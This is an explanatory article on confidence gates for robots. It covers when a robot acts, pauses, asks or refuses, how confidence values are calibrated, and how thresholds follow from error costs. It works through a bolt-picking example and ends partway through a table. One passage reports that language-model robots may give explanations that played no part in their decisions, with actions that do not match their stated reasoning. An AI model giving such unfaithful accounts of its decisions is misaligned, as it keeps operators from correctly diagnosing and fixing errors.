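# Confidence Thresholds for Robot Actions, and Questioning a Robot About Its Decisions

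## What it means for a robot to act on its confidence and to be questioned

A robot that relies on cameras, other sensors and human instructions is seldom certain of its situation. Many robots therefore compute a confidence value, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that a statement such as "this grasp will hold" is true. A confidence gate is a rule that has the robot act when this value is above a threshold, and pause, ask a person or refuse when it is below. The robot's operators, the people who supervise it or have to account for it, also need to question it about what it did, why it did that rather than something else, and what it would do in a different case.

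Suppose an operator tells a robot arm in a fenced assembly cell, "Put a bolt in tray 1." The cell stocks three kinds of bolt, say M5, M6 and M8, and the instruction fits all of them. A sensor has also picked up a shape near the trays that could be a technician or a jacket on a stand. The instruction and the three bolt types come from *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), which studies how a robot run by a language model should respond to instructions that are clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. The study's production cell has ten safety rules, including rules on the arm's speed when a person is in the zone and on any motion towards that person. The tests used written scenes and no robot moved, so they evaluate the choice of response but not the movement itself.

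### Four responses and their costs

| Response | Right when | Cost when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The robot has the right bolt and nobody is within reach | A wrong bolt goes into the product, or the arm hits the technician |
| Pause | A little more sensor data would settle whether the shape is a person | The line stands still for nothing |
| Ask | Only the operator knows which bolt the job needs | The operator loses time on a needless question |
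| Refuse | The cell lacks the part, the action breaks a safety rule, or the speaker has no authority over the robot | Work that the robot could have done stays undone |

A robot arm that pauses looks the same to an observer as one that stops to ask a question, but pausing and asking draw on different sources of information. Pausing helps when a change in the robot's surroundings will soon resolve the uncertainty, for instance when an unidentified shape by the trays walks away. If the robot is unsure which bolt the operator meant, it needs to ask, because waiting won't provide that information.

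Derner weights carrying out an unsafe instruction twenty times as heavily as asking a needless question, and refusing a clear instruction four times as heavily. These weights reflect a preference, and another factory could choose others, but almost any sensible choice makes the robot more reluctant to act than to ask. However, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that a robot that hands over control too readily can overwhelm its operators and add delay, leaving little of the autonomy that justified buying it. Derner also cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused.

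### Planners, VLAs and the places for a gate

Two kinds of learned system now make many of the decisions in such robots. A language-model planner takes the instruction and a description of the scene and produces a list of calls to skills the robot already has: find an M6 bolt, grasp it, move to tray 1, release. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces the robot's movements themselves. According to *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025), a VLA takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language as input, and developers usually build it on a model already trained on images and text. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA and RT-2, produce movements as tokens, the discrete units that language models output, with one token for each dimension of the movement. Others use a technique called flow matching to generate continuous motion, which gives smooth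 control at a high rate.

A robot can check its confidence against a threshold before it accepts an instruction. This confidence concerns what the person meant and whether the request is possible and permitted. In the bolt example, if M5, M6 and M8 are equally likely, each reading has a confidence of about 0.33, and the robot should ask which size the person meant.

Once the operator has answered "M6", a gate before each planned step can check the robot's confidence that the plan is right. The planner might send the arm to a bin that held M6 bolts last week, or skip the step that checks the zone for people. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) describes confidence in wrong plans as a considerable obstacle to using language models to plan robot actions. It proposes estimating the planner's uncertainty and, separately, the plan's expected success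 rate before execution, so that the robot can halt or call for help.

Last, a robot can be uncertain during the movement itself. The instruction is clear and the plan is sound, but the bolt may be slipping in the gripper. The robot then needs to judge whether this movement will succeed, and the answer changes from moment to moment. *VLAConf* (2026) estimates a VLA's chance of completing its task from the network's internal features, instead of from action-token probabilities or repeated sampling. Token probabilities are easier to read out, but Zollo and Zemel point out that training ties them to the next action and only indirectly to task success. Zollo and Zemel treat these probabilities as a proxy for the chance of success, to be checked against outcomes.

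The architecture affects which of these places exist. When a planner sits on top of a separate controller, a gate can inspect the written plan, though Sinha and colleagues note that mismatches in timing or representation between the two layers can cause unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. A VLA replaces the boundary between the layers with learned representations. Unless the model also writes out its reasoning, there may be no plan to inspect before the arm moves, and the designer has to rely more on the checks at either end.

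### Why one number cannot serve for all three

Multiplying a robot's confidence estimates for each step gives a legitimate estimate of overall success if each one assumes that the earlier steps went right, but the product doesn't show which step is doubtful. If the robot assigns 0.40 to its reading of the instruction, 0.99 to the plan and 0.98 to the movement, the product is about 0.39. The product is the same if the reading gets 0.98 and the movement gets 0.40, say because of a worn gripper. A short question to the operator fixes the problem in the first case but not in the second, since the operator's answer can't repair the gripper.

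Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, also criticise systems that reduce a check on a proposed movement to one score, because the score hides what is uncertain and therefore how the robot should respond. Their system chooses between carrying out a movement, asking what the person meant, and asking a person to step in and correct the movement. They criticise KnowNo, an influential method for deciding when a language-model planner should ask for help, for assuming that the robot can execute whatever plan it picks. Conversely, a gate can stop a robot that was about to succeed. A VLA may spread its probability over several movements simply because there are several good ways to grasp a cup, and this happens if the gate treats the spread as doubt.

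*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014; first published in 2009) distinguishes two kinds of situation in which a robot may be unsure what to do: ambiguous ones, where similar past examples called for different actions, and unfamiliar ones, which resemble no past example. Low classifier confidence identifies ambiguous situations but can miss unfamiliar ones. If the training examples form a ring around an empty region, many classifiers are most confident in the middle of the ring, where there are no examples. Chernova and Veloso therefore added a second test, which treats a situation as unfamiliar if its distance to the nearest past example is more than three times the average nearest-neighbor distance in the data.

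None of these numbers measures the chance that a technician is by the trays. The robot can be right about the M6 bolt, the plan and the grasp, and still injure someone on the way. Sinha and colleagues say that uncertainty alone is unlikely to capture every safety-critical situation, and the bolt case supports this. The robot needs a separate estimate of the chance that a person is within reach, with a much stricter threshold.

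### What calibration adds

How strict a confidence threshold of 0.95 is depends on the robot's calibration, which is how closely its confidence values match how often it is right. If a robot is calibrated, about 95% of the decisions it assigns a confidence of 0.95 turn out to be right.

If the robot reports a confidence of 0.95 for each of 200 bolt picks and only 140 are correct, a gate with a threshold of 0.9 still lets all 200 through. An operator who reads 0.95 as the chance of being correct expects about ten wrong bolts and gets sixty. Raising the threshold to 0.99 may or may not help. If right decisions tend to receive higher numbers than wrong ones, a higher threshold will raise act-only precision, which is the share of correct decisions among those the robot acted on. It will also lower coverage, the share of cases in which the gate lets the robot act. Measuring the size of these changes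 requires counting outcomes. If the errors carry the highest numbers, as in the middle of Chernova and Veloso's ring, a higher threshold will lower act-only precision as well as coverage.

A model's confidence scores can rank its answers well without being well calibrated. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Gemini model could predict a person's next action in first-person kitchen videos before it began. A robot sharing a workspace needs such predictions, but committing to one too early can be dangerous, and waiting for certainty leaves the robot unable to act. The researchers queried the model five times per clip and combined the ranked answers in several ways. The method that most often placed the true action in its top ten also had the largest calibration error on its first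 choice, while a single uncombined answer had the smallest. Yet the same method kept its accuracy higher when the researchers accepted only answers above a confidence threshold. Its confidence scores were useful for sorting cases, but a designer could not take a score of 0.9 to mean a 90% chance of being right.

Calibration alone is not enough to make a robot's confidence useful for deciding when it should act. A robot that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports 0.8 every time is perfectly calibrated, but a confidence threshold would either allow every task or block every task. Its confidence also has to differ between tasks that will succeed and tasks that will fail.

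### From the reject option to "This one?"

The idea of a machine that declines to decide is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that a pattern recogniser that may withhold its answer does best to reject a case when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. That threshold is set by how bad an error is relative to a rejection. The rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. Thirty years later, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, which is the calibration problem again. The paper proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

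Chow's recogniser could give an answer or withhold one. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) added a third option, asking the user. His program LookOut read a user's email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar, whichever had the highest expected utility. This gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting. The thresholds change with the circumstances. When the user is deep in other work, an unwanted interruption is more disruptive, so the program needs a higher probability before it acts.

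Chernova and Veloso applied the scheme to agents that learn from a teacher. Their agent, tested in a driving simulator, acted on its own when its confidence was high enough and otherwise paused to request a demonstration. It kept sensing while it waited, and resumed without help if the situation became clear. It needed fewer demonstrations than when the teacher decided what to show. The method depends on the agent being able to pause safely, which is easier in a simulator than in a factory or on a road.

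*Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback* (Whitney, Rosen and colleagues, Brown University, 2017) tested a physical robot that could choose whether to act or ask a question. Sixteen people asked it for one of six objects (two bowls, two markers and two spoons) by speaking and pointing. The robot could hand over an object, wait, or move its gripper above its best guess and ask, "This one?" It gained 10 points for handing over the right object and lost 12.5 for a wrong one, 6 for asking a question and 1 for waiting. When identical objects lay close together, asking only when unsure was 11.1% more accurate than never asking. When they lay far apart, it saved 3.28 seconds per request compared with always asking. Always asking did not improve accuracy, partly because the speech recogniser could mishear each reply, and it repeatedly mistook "yes" for "hand".

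### Why the gate and the questions belong together

The Brown robot's good behaviour misled people who used it. Six of the sixteen participants believed that it understood phrases such as "to the left of", although its language model could recognise only the names of objects. Brown University's *Robot uses social feedback to fetch objects intelligently* (2017) reports that participants also thought it might be following their gaze. In MIT Technology Review's *This Robot Knows When It's Confused and Asks for Help*, Jim Boerkoel, a specialist in human-robot interaction, says that a request for help conveys the robot's intent and its grasp of its own limitations. The request does show that the robot is unsure, but not what information it is using, and the participants filled that gap by assuming abilities it lacked.

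An operator in the bolt cell has to ask why the robot acted, and a gate makes a truthful answer possible. Suppose the robot put an M8 bolt in tray 1, and the operator asks why it did not check first. The robot's confidence in the reading "M8" was 0.93, above the 0.90 threshold for acting, and the estimated chance of a person within reach was below its limit. An honest answer has to cite these quantities because they determined the action. They also show that the robot would have asked if the threshold had been 0.95. Derner could rerun the gate's decisions under ten other sets of costs from the stored probabilities, without querying the language models again, and describes the resulting choice as "explicit and inspectable".

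A language model can also produce an explanation on request, such as that tray 1 usually takes M8 bolts. The explanation may be true of the factory but have played no part in the decision. Sinha and colleagues describe robots whose actions don't match their stated reasoning, or which do the right thing for the wrong internal reasons, and warn that such mismatches make robots harder to oversee and their failures harder to predict. An operator who believes the explanation will relabel the tray and leave the threshold that let the bolt through unchanged.

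The gate's numbers fully explain why the robot acted instead of asking, but not why "M8" scored 0.93, which the operator may ask next. A neural network produced that score, and the gate did not check how.

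## Obtaining a confidence value and calibrating it

Before the arm in the bolt cell moves, its software has to produce the confidence value of 0.93 that the gate compares with the threshold. A developer can obtain such a value in several ways. Some take more time and compute to run than others, mainly because the software has to request more generations (complete answers) from the model.

| Source | What it needs | Cost per decision |
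|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | A model that exposes its output probabilities | One generation |
| Agreement among repeated samples | A model whose answers can vary when the prompt stays the same | One generation per sample, so five or ten in the studies below |
| Stated probability | A prompt that asks for a number | One generation |
| Graded scores | A prompt that asks for a rating of each risk, and labelled cases for turning ratings into probabilities | One generation for all the ratings |
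| Agreement between camera views | Several images of the same object, and a way to compare captions by meaning | One caption per view |

### Token probabilities

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt asks for a single letter, with A for M5, B for M6 and C for M8, the probability of "B" can be used directly as the confidence that the operator meant M6. For longer answers, the developer has to combine the token probabilities, often by taking their geometric mean so that length alone doesn't lower the score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes token probabilities as the only confidence signal that a language model has by construction. Many providers hide them, though. Derner tested three models, each with and without a reasoning step, and only one of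 the six configurations returned usable token probabilities.

The same answer can also get very different token probabilities depending on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' answers to four sets of quiz and exam questions and changed only the prompt that preceded each answer when they measured its probability. The probabilities averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The lower values understated the models' accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and the higher values overstated it in all 20.

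The ranking of the answers by confidence changed as well. Kim and Kang measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. A developer who rewords a planner's prompt should therefore expect the confidence values to change even where the plans stay the same.

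### Agreement among repeated samples

When token probabilities are unavailable, the software can ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and count how often each answer appears. If eight out of ten answers are M6, the estimated confidence is 0.8. In practice, the answers usually all agree. Derner sampled ten answers on whether each of 432 household instructions was clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. All ten agreed for 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model configuration.

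If a model assigns a probability of 0.99 to one answer, ten independent samples will all give that answer about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). At 0.95, they will all agree about 60% of the time. Ten matching samples therefore aren't enough to tell a model that would give a different answer once in 20 tries from one that would do so once in 1,000. A hundred samples would separate those two models better, but would take ten times as much computation.

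Taking more samples doesn't help when a model misreads an instruction the same way every time. In Derner's household test, all ten votes from one configuration were "clear" on 199 instructions, but 38 of these were labeled as not clear. Some of those labels may be debatable, but the gate could not use the votes to separate the 38 from the other 161.

Treating a unanimous vote as certainty would be rash, so Derner adds a small pseudo-count ν to each of the four conditions. A condition with n of N votes gets the probability

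(n + ν) / (N + 4ν).

With ten matching votes, ν = 0.1 gives a confidence of 0.97 and ν = 0.5 gives 0.875. The value of ν is fitted to labelled cases, and if nearly all votes are unanimous, it sets the confidence of nearly every decision.

### Stated probabilities and graded scores

The easiest way to get a confidence value is to ask the model to write down the probability that its answer is right. *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that developers don't explicitly train language models to do this. It adds training with a penalty that is smallest when the stated percentage is as close as possible to the true chance of being right, so a model that is right two times in three should write 67%.

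Stated numbers also tend to be coarse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way around this for models that expose token probabilities. After the model writes "0.", the software reads the probabilities of the ten possible next digits and averages the values the digits stand for, weighted by probability, counting a 9 as 0.95 and a 7 as 0.75. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the digit 9 and 0.4 to the digit 7, the confidence is 0.87.

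Kim and Kang found a more basic weakness in stated confidence. When they supplied answers for the models to rate, the models gave nearly the same confidence to correct answers as to plausible wrong ones, and they rated their own mistakes higher. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the prompt used to measure token confidence changed whether stated or token confidence was better calibrated. Good calibration of one signal is therefore no evidence about the other, so a developer has to test the signal that the gate will use.

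Derner has the model give an instruction graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, each from 0 to 1, in a single answer. An ambiguity score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of such instructions are ambiguous, so a regression on labelled cases has to convert the scores into probabilities. The scores' advantage over the vote is that they can differ between two instructions that both received ten votes for "clear". CATWAY combines the scores with the vote and needs eleven generations per decision. Derner's whole study used about 250,000 calls to small models and cost roughly $41, which suggests that the wait for an answer will matter more to most factories than the price.

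### Agreement between camera views

A planner that sends the arm to "the bin of M6 bolts" relies on a description that the robot stored earlier, perhaps from one bad camera angle. Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, present UQ-DAAAM, a robot memory from MIT that estimates how far to trust each stored description. It works as follows:

1. The system picks three images in which the object is large and well centred, and a vision-language model writes a caption for each.
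2. A text encoder turns each caption into a vector of length 1, so that captions with similar meanings point in similar directions.
3. The system lengthens the vectors of captions whose tokens had low probabilities.
4. It computes the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of products between these vectors, after adding a tiny constant to the diagonal. This measures the volume that the vectors span.
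5. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system captions up to two more views, and a language model merges the captions, preferring the later ones where they conflict.

If two captions have vectors of length 1 with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². It is about 0.10 when the captions nearly agree (s = 0.95) and 0.75 when they differ more (s = 0.5).

One object in the test recordings was captioned as a trash can, a catch basin and a water valve. Two further views both produced "concrete block", the uncertainty score fell from 0.899 to 0.725, and the memory stored the object as a concrete block. That label may well be right, but the lower score shows only that the new captions agreed. UQ-DAAAM brought 92.3% of its uncertain objects below the threshold, compared with 34.2% when the extra views went to objects with poor images, but this is weak evidence of accuracy for the same reason.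 The better evidence is that accuracy on questions about the recorded scenes rose from 71.1% to 76.1%. The average error in locating objects also fell, from 41.8 to 37.8 metres, although it grew on the longest recordings.

The system processed 13.5 frames a second on one graphics card, faster than the 10 that the camera supplied. But it requested the extra captions while shutting down after a recording, so this speed doesn't show that a robot could get them in time for a decision.

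### Measuring calibration

To check any of these numbers, a developer needs decisions that have known outcomes and were not used to fit the system. A reliability diagram groups these decisions into bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0, and plots the share of correct decisions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. Calibrated values lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

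The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and the share right, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Suppose a robot makes 100 decisions at two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Decisions | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
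| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0 |

The ECE is only 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09 because it averages the 60 overconfident decisions with the 40 calibrated ones. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 acts on only the 60 overconfident decisions, so 80% of its actions are right when the operator expects 95%.

The robot was right 74 times in 100, so reporting 0.74 every time would bring its ECE to zero, although a gate can't use a constant value. Two other measures reward confidence that differs between good and bad decisions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. It is 0.201 for the robot in the table and 0.192 for one that always reports 0.74. A robot that reports 0.80 and 0.65 for the two groups gets 0.187, the best of the three. (Some authors sum the score over all possible answers,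 which gives a range of 0 to 2, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.)

The negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the robot gave to what happened. It heavily penalizes confident errors. A wrong decision made with 0.99 confidence adds 4.6 to the sum, compared with 0.7 for one made with 0.5 confidence. Correcting the 0.95 in the table to 0.80 lowers the negative log-likelihood from 0.64 to 0.56.

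### Three ways to correct the values

If the values are off, the developer can leave the model alone and fit a correction on held-out labelled cases.

**Temperature scaling** adjusts the raw scores, or logits, that a network computes for each option. The usual conversion raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, so scores of 4 for M6, 2 for M5 and 1 for M8 become probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same number T. With T = 2, the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The developer tries different values of T on the held-out cases and keeps the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood. Stated probabilities have no logits, so Derner raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

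**Platt scaling** uses only the top option's score, s. The developer marks each held-out decision as right or wrong and fits a logistic regression to predict that label from s. The confidence is then 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)). With a = 0.8 and b = −2, a score of 4 gives a confidence of 0.77. The two parameters, a and b, let the method shift the scores as well as scale them.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the chance of being right never falls as raw confidence rises. The developer sorts the held-out cases by raw confidence and checks how the share that were right changes. Wherever that share drops, the method merges the neighbouring groups and gives them their common average. For example, four equal-sized groups with 50%, 70%, 60% and 90% right would become 50%, 65%, 65% and 90%. The method can fit almost any rising curve, but the top step, which a strict gate depends on, may be based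 on very few cases.

None of the three changes which option comes first. If the robot preferred M6 before the correction, it still does.

### Calibration of an assistive device

*When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) compared the three methods for a device meant to support the movements of people with tremor or ataxia. Such a device has to predict what its wearer is about to do, and pushing the arm towards the wrong action could throw the wearer off balance. The data came from EGTEA Gaze+, a set of first-person recordings of 32 people working in kitchens. A small network predicted the next action from 21 categories, such as "cut" and "pour", using two seconds of gaze, hand and scene data that ended half a second before the action began.

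In each of three rounds, the researchers trained the network on 24 people, fitted the corrections on 4 others and tested on the remaining 4. Keeping the groups separate matters because a new wearer's habits won't be in the training data either.

| Correction | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.403 | 0.964 | 2.73 | 40.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.071 | 0.785 | 2.22 | 40.2% |
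| Platt scaling | 0.085 | 0.753 | 2.06 | 40.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.039 | – | – | 39.9% |

Before calibration, the network was right about 40% of the time, but its average confidence was roughly 0.8. Isotonic regression removed nine tenths of the calibration error. The researchers applied it only to the top option, so isotonic regression has no comparable Brier score or negative log-likelihood. Platt scaling had a higher expected calibration error than temperature scaling but a better Brier score and negative log-likelihood, so the ranking of methods can depend on the measure.

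Gaus and colleagues then replayed the recordings through a gate that either assisted or held back. With no threshold, act-only precision was about 0.40. A middle setting gave coverage of about 0.5 and precision of about 0.65, and a cautious one gave coverage of about 0.25 and precision close to 0.80. Out of 100 moments, the cautious setting would assist correctly about 20 times and wrongly about 5 times. It would hold back the other 75 times, though the prediction would have been right in about 20 of them. Holding back this often is tolerable for this device because it then follows the wearer's arm. It would be less tolerable on a production line, which would stand still three quarters of the time.

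The network remained a weak predictor, and calibration only made this visible in its confidence values. At a threshold of 0.5, precision rose from 0.62 without calibration to 0.80 with it, a gain of 29% (the paper gives 47%), but coverage fell by more than half. Much of that gain may come from acting less often, which a higher threshold on the uncalibrated values could also have achieved.

Gaus and colleagues also report higher precision after calibration at any fixed coverage. Isotonic regression can't cause this, because it ranks decisions in the same order, apart from ties, so the gate admits the same ones. Temperature scaling can reorder decisions slightly when there are more than two options. The network would need better information or better training for a large improvement.

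The image-question tests in *Remember with Confidence* also show that the best-calibrated score may not be the most useful. Zhang and colleagues' uncertainty score had the lowest ECE of five methods, about 0.04, on answers to questions about single images. But a rival method, EigenScore, gave higher accuracy on all three question sets when the model could decline its most uncertain questions, averaged over all rates of declining. Zhang and colleagues write that their own score ranked first on this measure, but their results table contradicts this.

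### What a threshold guarantees

Calibration does let a developer put a floor under act-only precision. Call the threshold τ, and let ε be the largest gap between average confidence and the share right in any bin above it. Among the decisions on which the robot acts, the share right is then at least their average confidence minus ε. Their average confidence is at least τ, because the gate blocked everything lower. Gaus and colleagues therefore obtain

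act-only precision ≥ τ − ε.

With a threshold of 0.8 and a gap of at most 0.05, at least 75% of the actions should be right.

The overall ECE is the wrong value to use for ε, as the example of 100 decisions shows. With a threshold of 0.90 and an ECE of 0.09, precision should have been at least 0.81, but it was 0.80. The gap above the threshold was 0.15, and the ECE was smaller because it also included the well-calibrated decisions below the threshold.

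If a bin boundary falls on the threshold, the average gap between confidence and accuracy above the threshold can be as large as the ECE divided by the coverage, which in the example is 0.09 / 0.6, or 0.15. A stricter threshold lowers the coverage, so the same overall ECE allows a larger average gap among the decisions that the robot carries out. At a coverage of 0.25, even an ECE of 0.039 allows an average gap of about 0.16.

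### When samples agree on the wrong action

Du and colleagues, who showed that ranking and calibration can diverge when Gemini predicts people's kitchen actions, also found that agreement between runs can be misleading. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite five times per clip and used the share of runs that agreed on the top action as one confidence value. On EGTEA Gaze+, the top action was right 16% of the time and the ECE was 0.60. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the average confidence was about 0.76, so roughly four in five runs agreed on an action that was usually wrong. On EPIC-KITCHENS-100, only 3% of the top actions were right and the ECE was again 0.60. A single run had an ECE of about 0.25 on both datasets.

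The researchers also measured how well confidence matched the chance that the true action was in the top ten, which matters for a robot that keeps several possibilities open. They used the average of the ten confidence values as the confidence in the whole list. One method, which combined the runs by comparing actions in pairs, had a calibration error of 0.387 on EGTEA Gaze+ but only 0.027 on EPIC-KITCHENS-100.

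The small figure is largely a coincidence. This method's values add up to at most 1, so the average of ten can't exceed 0.1, and the list contained the true action 12.4% of the time on EPIC-KITCHENS-100. On EGTEA Gaze+, the list contained it 48.7% of the time. When options exclude one another, the confidence that one of them is right should be the sum of their probabilities.

The method of combining samples can also change what the robot does. In one clip with a threshold of 0.39, a majority vote left three candidate actions, including the right one, and a robot could have asked about them. The pairwise method left only one candidate, which was wrong, and the single run left none. This test used one small model in a simulated gate, but a developer can repeat the comparison on any robot's own data.

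### When the setting changes

A calibration map records how often the robot was right at each confidence value in one setting, but the same raw value can correspond to a different accuracy in another. In Derner's tests, one configuration was right on 161 of its 199 unanimous "clear" votes in the household and on all 42 such votes in a production cell and a delivery robot's building. A map from the household made it look less reliable in those two settings than it was. Using a map from an easy setting in a hard one is more dangerous, because it makes the robot look more reliable than it is.

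*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that a method combining stated confidence with agreement among samples had an expected calibration error of 0.18 on questions like those in training and 0.31 on different ones. Extra training in calibration reduced these errors to 0.10 and 0.18, so the error on unfamiliar questions was still as high as the original error on familiar ones. Derner cites research in which corrections such as Platt scaling made calibration worse in about a third of transfers to a new domain.

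Smaller changes can also affect calibration. When Gaus and colleagues removed the hand data or the scene data, accuracy fell to near chance, so a calibration map that assumes working sensors will be badly wrong if either input is lost. They also warn that the smooth movements in their recordings differ from those of people with tremor. Derner could call the commercial models only by names without a dated version, so a provider could update a model without notice. It makes sense to store the model's name, the prompt and the sampling settings with every calibration map, and to check the map again when any of them changes.

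Even without labels, an operator can tell that new data differ from the calibration data if the share of objects flagged as uncertain jumps. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold to flag the most uncertain 20% of objects in their calibration data, and it flagged 34.6% in the test recordings. A steady share is weaker evidence that the model is still accurate, since its predictions can agree with each other just as closely in a setting where they are wrong more often.

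### Labelled cases and the region above the threshold

Derner estimates that a new robot needs a few hundred labelled instructions covering every condition. CATWAY used 432 (178 clear, 84 ambiguous, 75 infeasible and 95 unsafe), and Derner did not test smaller sets. Temperature scaling has one parameter, so it can work with fewer cases than isotonic regression, which in effect estimates a separate value for each step of its curve.

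Similar cases provide less information than the same number of independent cases. Derner's 432 instructions formed 249 groups of related or near-identical items, and Gaus and colleagues fitted each correction on many moments from just four people. Related cases also have to stay on the same side of any split between fitting and testing, or the test results will look too good.

Checking the decisions above the threshold often takes more data than fitting the map. In the example, 48 of 60 were right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 88% for the true rate. To show with 95% confidence that precision is at least 95%, a developer needs 59 independent decisions above the threshold, all of them correct. To show with the same confidence that precision is at least 99%, the developer needs 299. If coverage is 25%, collecting that many decisions takes about 240 and 1,200 labelled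 cases, respectively.

A separate check of this region is simple to set up:

1. Fix the model, the prompt, the calibration map and the threshold.
2. Run them on new labelled cases that had no role in choosing any of these.
3. Keep only the cases in which the gate would have acted, and count how many were right.
4. Compare the lower end of the confidence interval with the precision that the job requires.
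5. Repeat the count for the cases in which an error could hurt someone, because a good average can hide a bad result there.

Once the robot is at work, its own record can extend the calibration check, but only to cases above the threshold. Someone eventually finds out whether the bolt was right when the arm acts, but usually nobody learns what would have happened when it holds back. The record can therefore show that a threshold is too low, but not that it is too high. Questions to the operator supply some of the missing outcomes. If the robot's best guess was M6 at 0.85 and the operator answers "M6", the robot has gained a labelled case from below the threshold.

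## Setting thresholds from the cost of each error

A calibrated confidence value gives the chance that an action is wrong, but the operator still has to decide how large a chance is acceptable. That depends on how bad an error would be compared with holding back.

### One threshold for two actions

Suppose a wrong bolt costs 5 units, a stop costs 1 and a right bolt costs nothing. If the robot's confidence is p, acting costs 5(1 − p) on average, which is less than 1 when p is above 0.8. In general, if an error costs L and holding back costs c, the robot should act when

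p > 1 − c/L.

The threshold rises to 0.95 if a wrong bolt costs 20, and to 0.99 if it costs 100. These thresholds follow Chow's rule of 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with the cost of an error fixed at 1 and the cost of withholding an answer written as c, so the machine withholds its answer when the highest probability is at most 1 − c. Because c can differ from case to case, a factory could lower the threshold when a stop is especially expensive, such as just before a delivery leaves.

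A yes-or-no question has two thresholds on the probability of yes. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), withholding an answer costs 0.2, so the machine answers yes above 0.8, answers no below 0.2, and withholds its answer in between. Poor calibration changes a decision only when it moves the probability across a threshold, so giving 0.96 instead of 0.88 makes no difference.

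### Two thresholds for three actions

A robot that can also refuse needs two thresholds, an upper one for acting and a lower one for refusing. Derner takes the method from Yao's theory of three-way decisions, which sorts cases into accept, defer and reject according to the expected cost of each choice.

Suppose the only doubt is whether the cell has the part. Acting costs 0 if the instruction is clear and 3 if it is infeasible. Asking costs 1 either way. Refusing costs 4 if the instruction is clear and 0 if it is infeasible. With p as the probability that the instruction is clear:

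- Acting beats asking when 3(1 − p) < 1, so when p is above 2/3.
- Refusing beats asking when 4p < 1, so when p is below 1/4.

The robot should ask when its confidence is between 1/4 and 2/3. If a question cost 2 instead of 1, acting would have a lower expected cost than asking above 1/3, and refusing would have a lower expected cost than asking below 1/2. Together these ranges cover every confidence level, so asking would never have the lowest expected cost. The robot would act above 3/7 and refuse below it.

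### A loss matrix for four kinds of instruction

Derner's gate, CATWAY, works from a loss matrix, which gives the cost of each response to a clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe instruction ("unsafe" includes orders from someone without authority over the robot):

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

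The gate multiplies each cost by the probability of its condition, adds up each row and picks the cheapest response:

- Act: 5p(ambiguous) + 3p(infeasible) + 20p(unsafe)
- Ask: p(clear) + p(infeasible) + 2p(unsafe)
- Refuse: 4p(clear) + 3p(ambiguous)

Acting is cheaper than asking when the first line is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

p(clear) > 5p(ambiguous) + 2p(infeasible) + 18p(unsafe).

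Refusing is cheaper than asking when 3p(clear) + 3p(ambiguous) < p(infeasible) + 2p(unsafe). The four probabilities add up to 1, so p(clear) + p(ambiguous) can be replaced with 1 − p(infeasible) − p(unsafe), which gives

4p(infeasible) + 5p(unsafe) > 3.

If neither condition holds, the robot asks. The table applies this rule to three instructions in the bolt cell and lists the probabilities in the order clear, ambiguous, infeasible, unsafe.

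| Probabilities | Act | Ask | Refuse | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.07, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 3.81 | Act |
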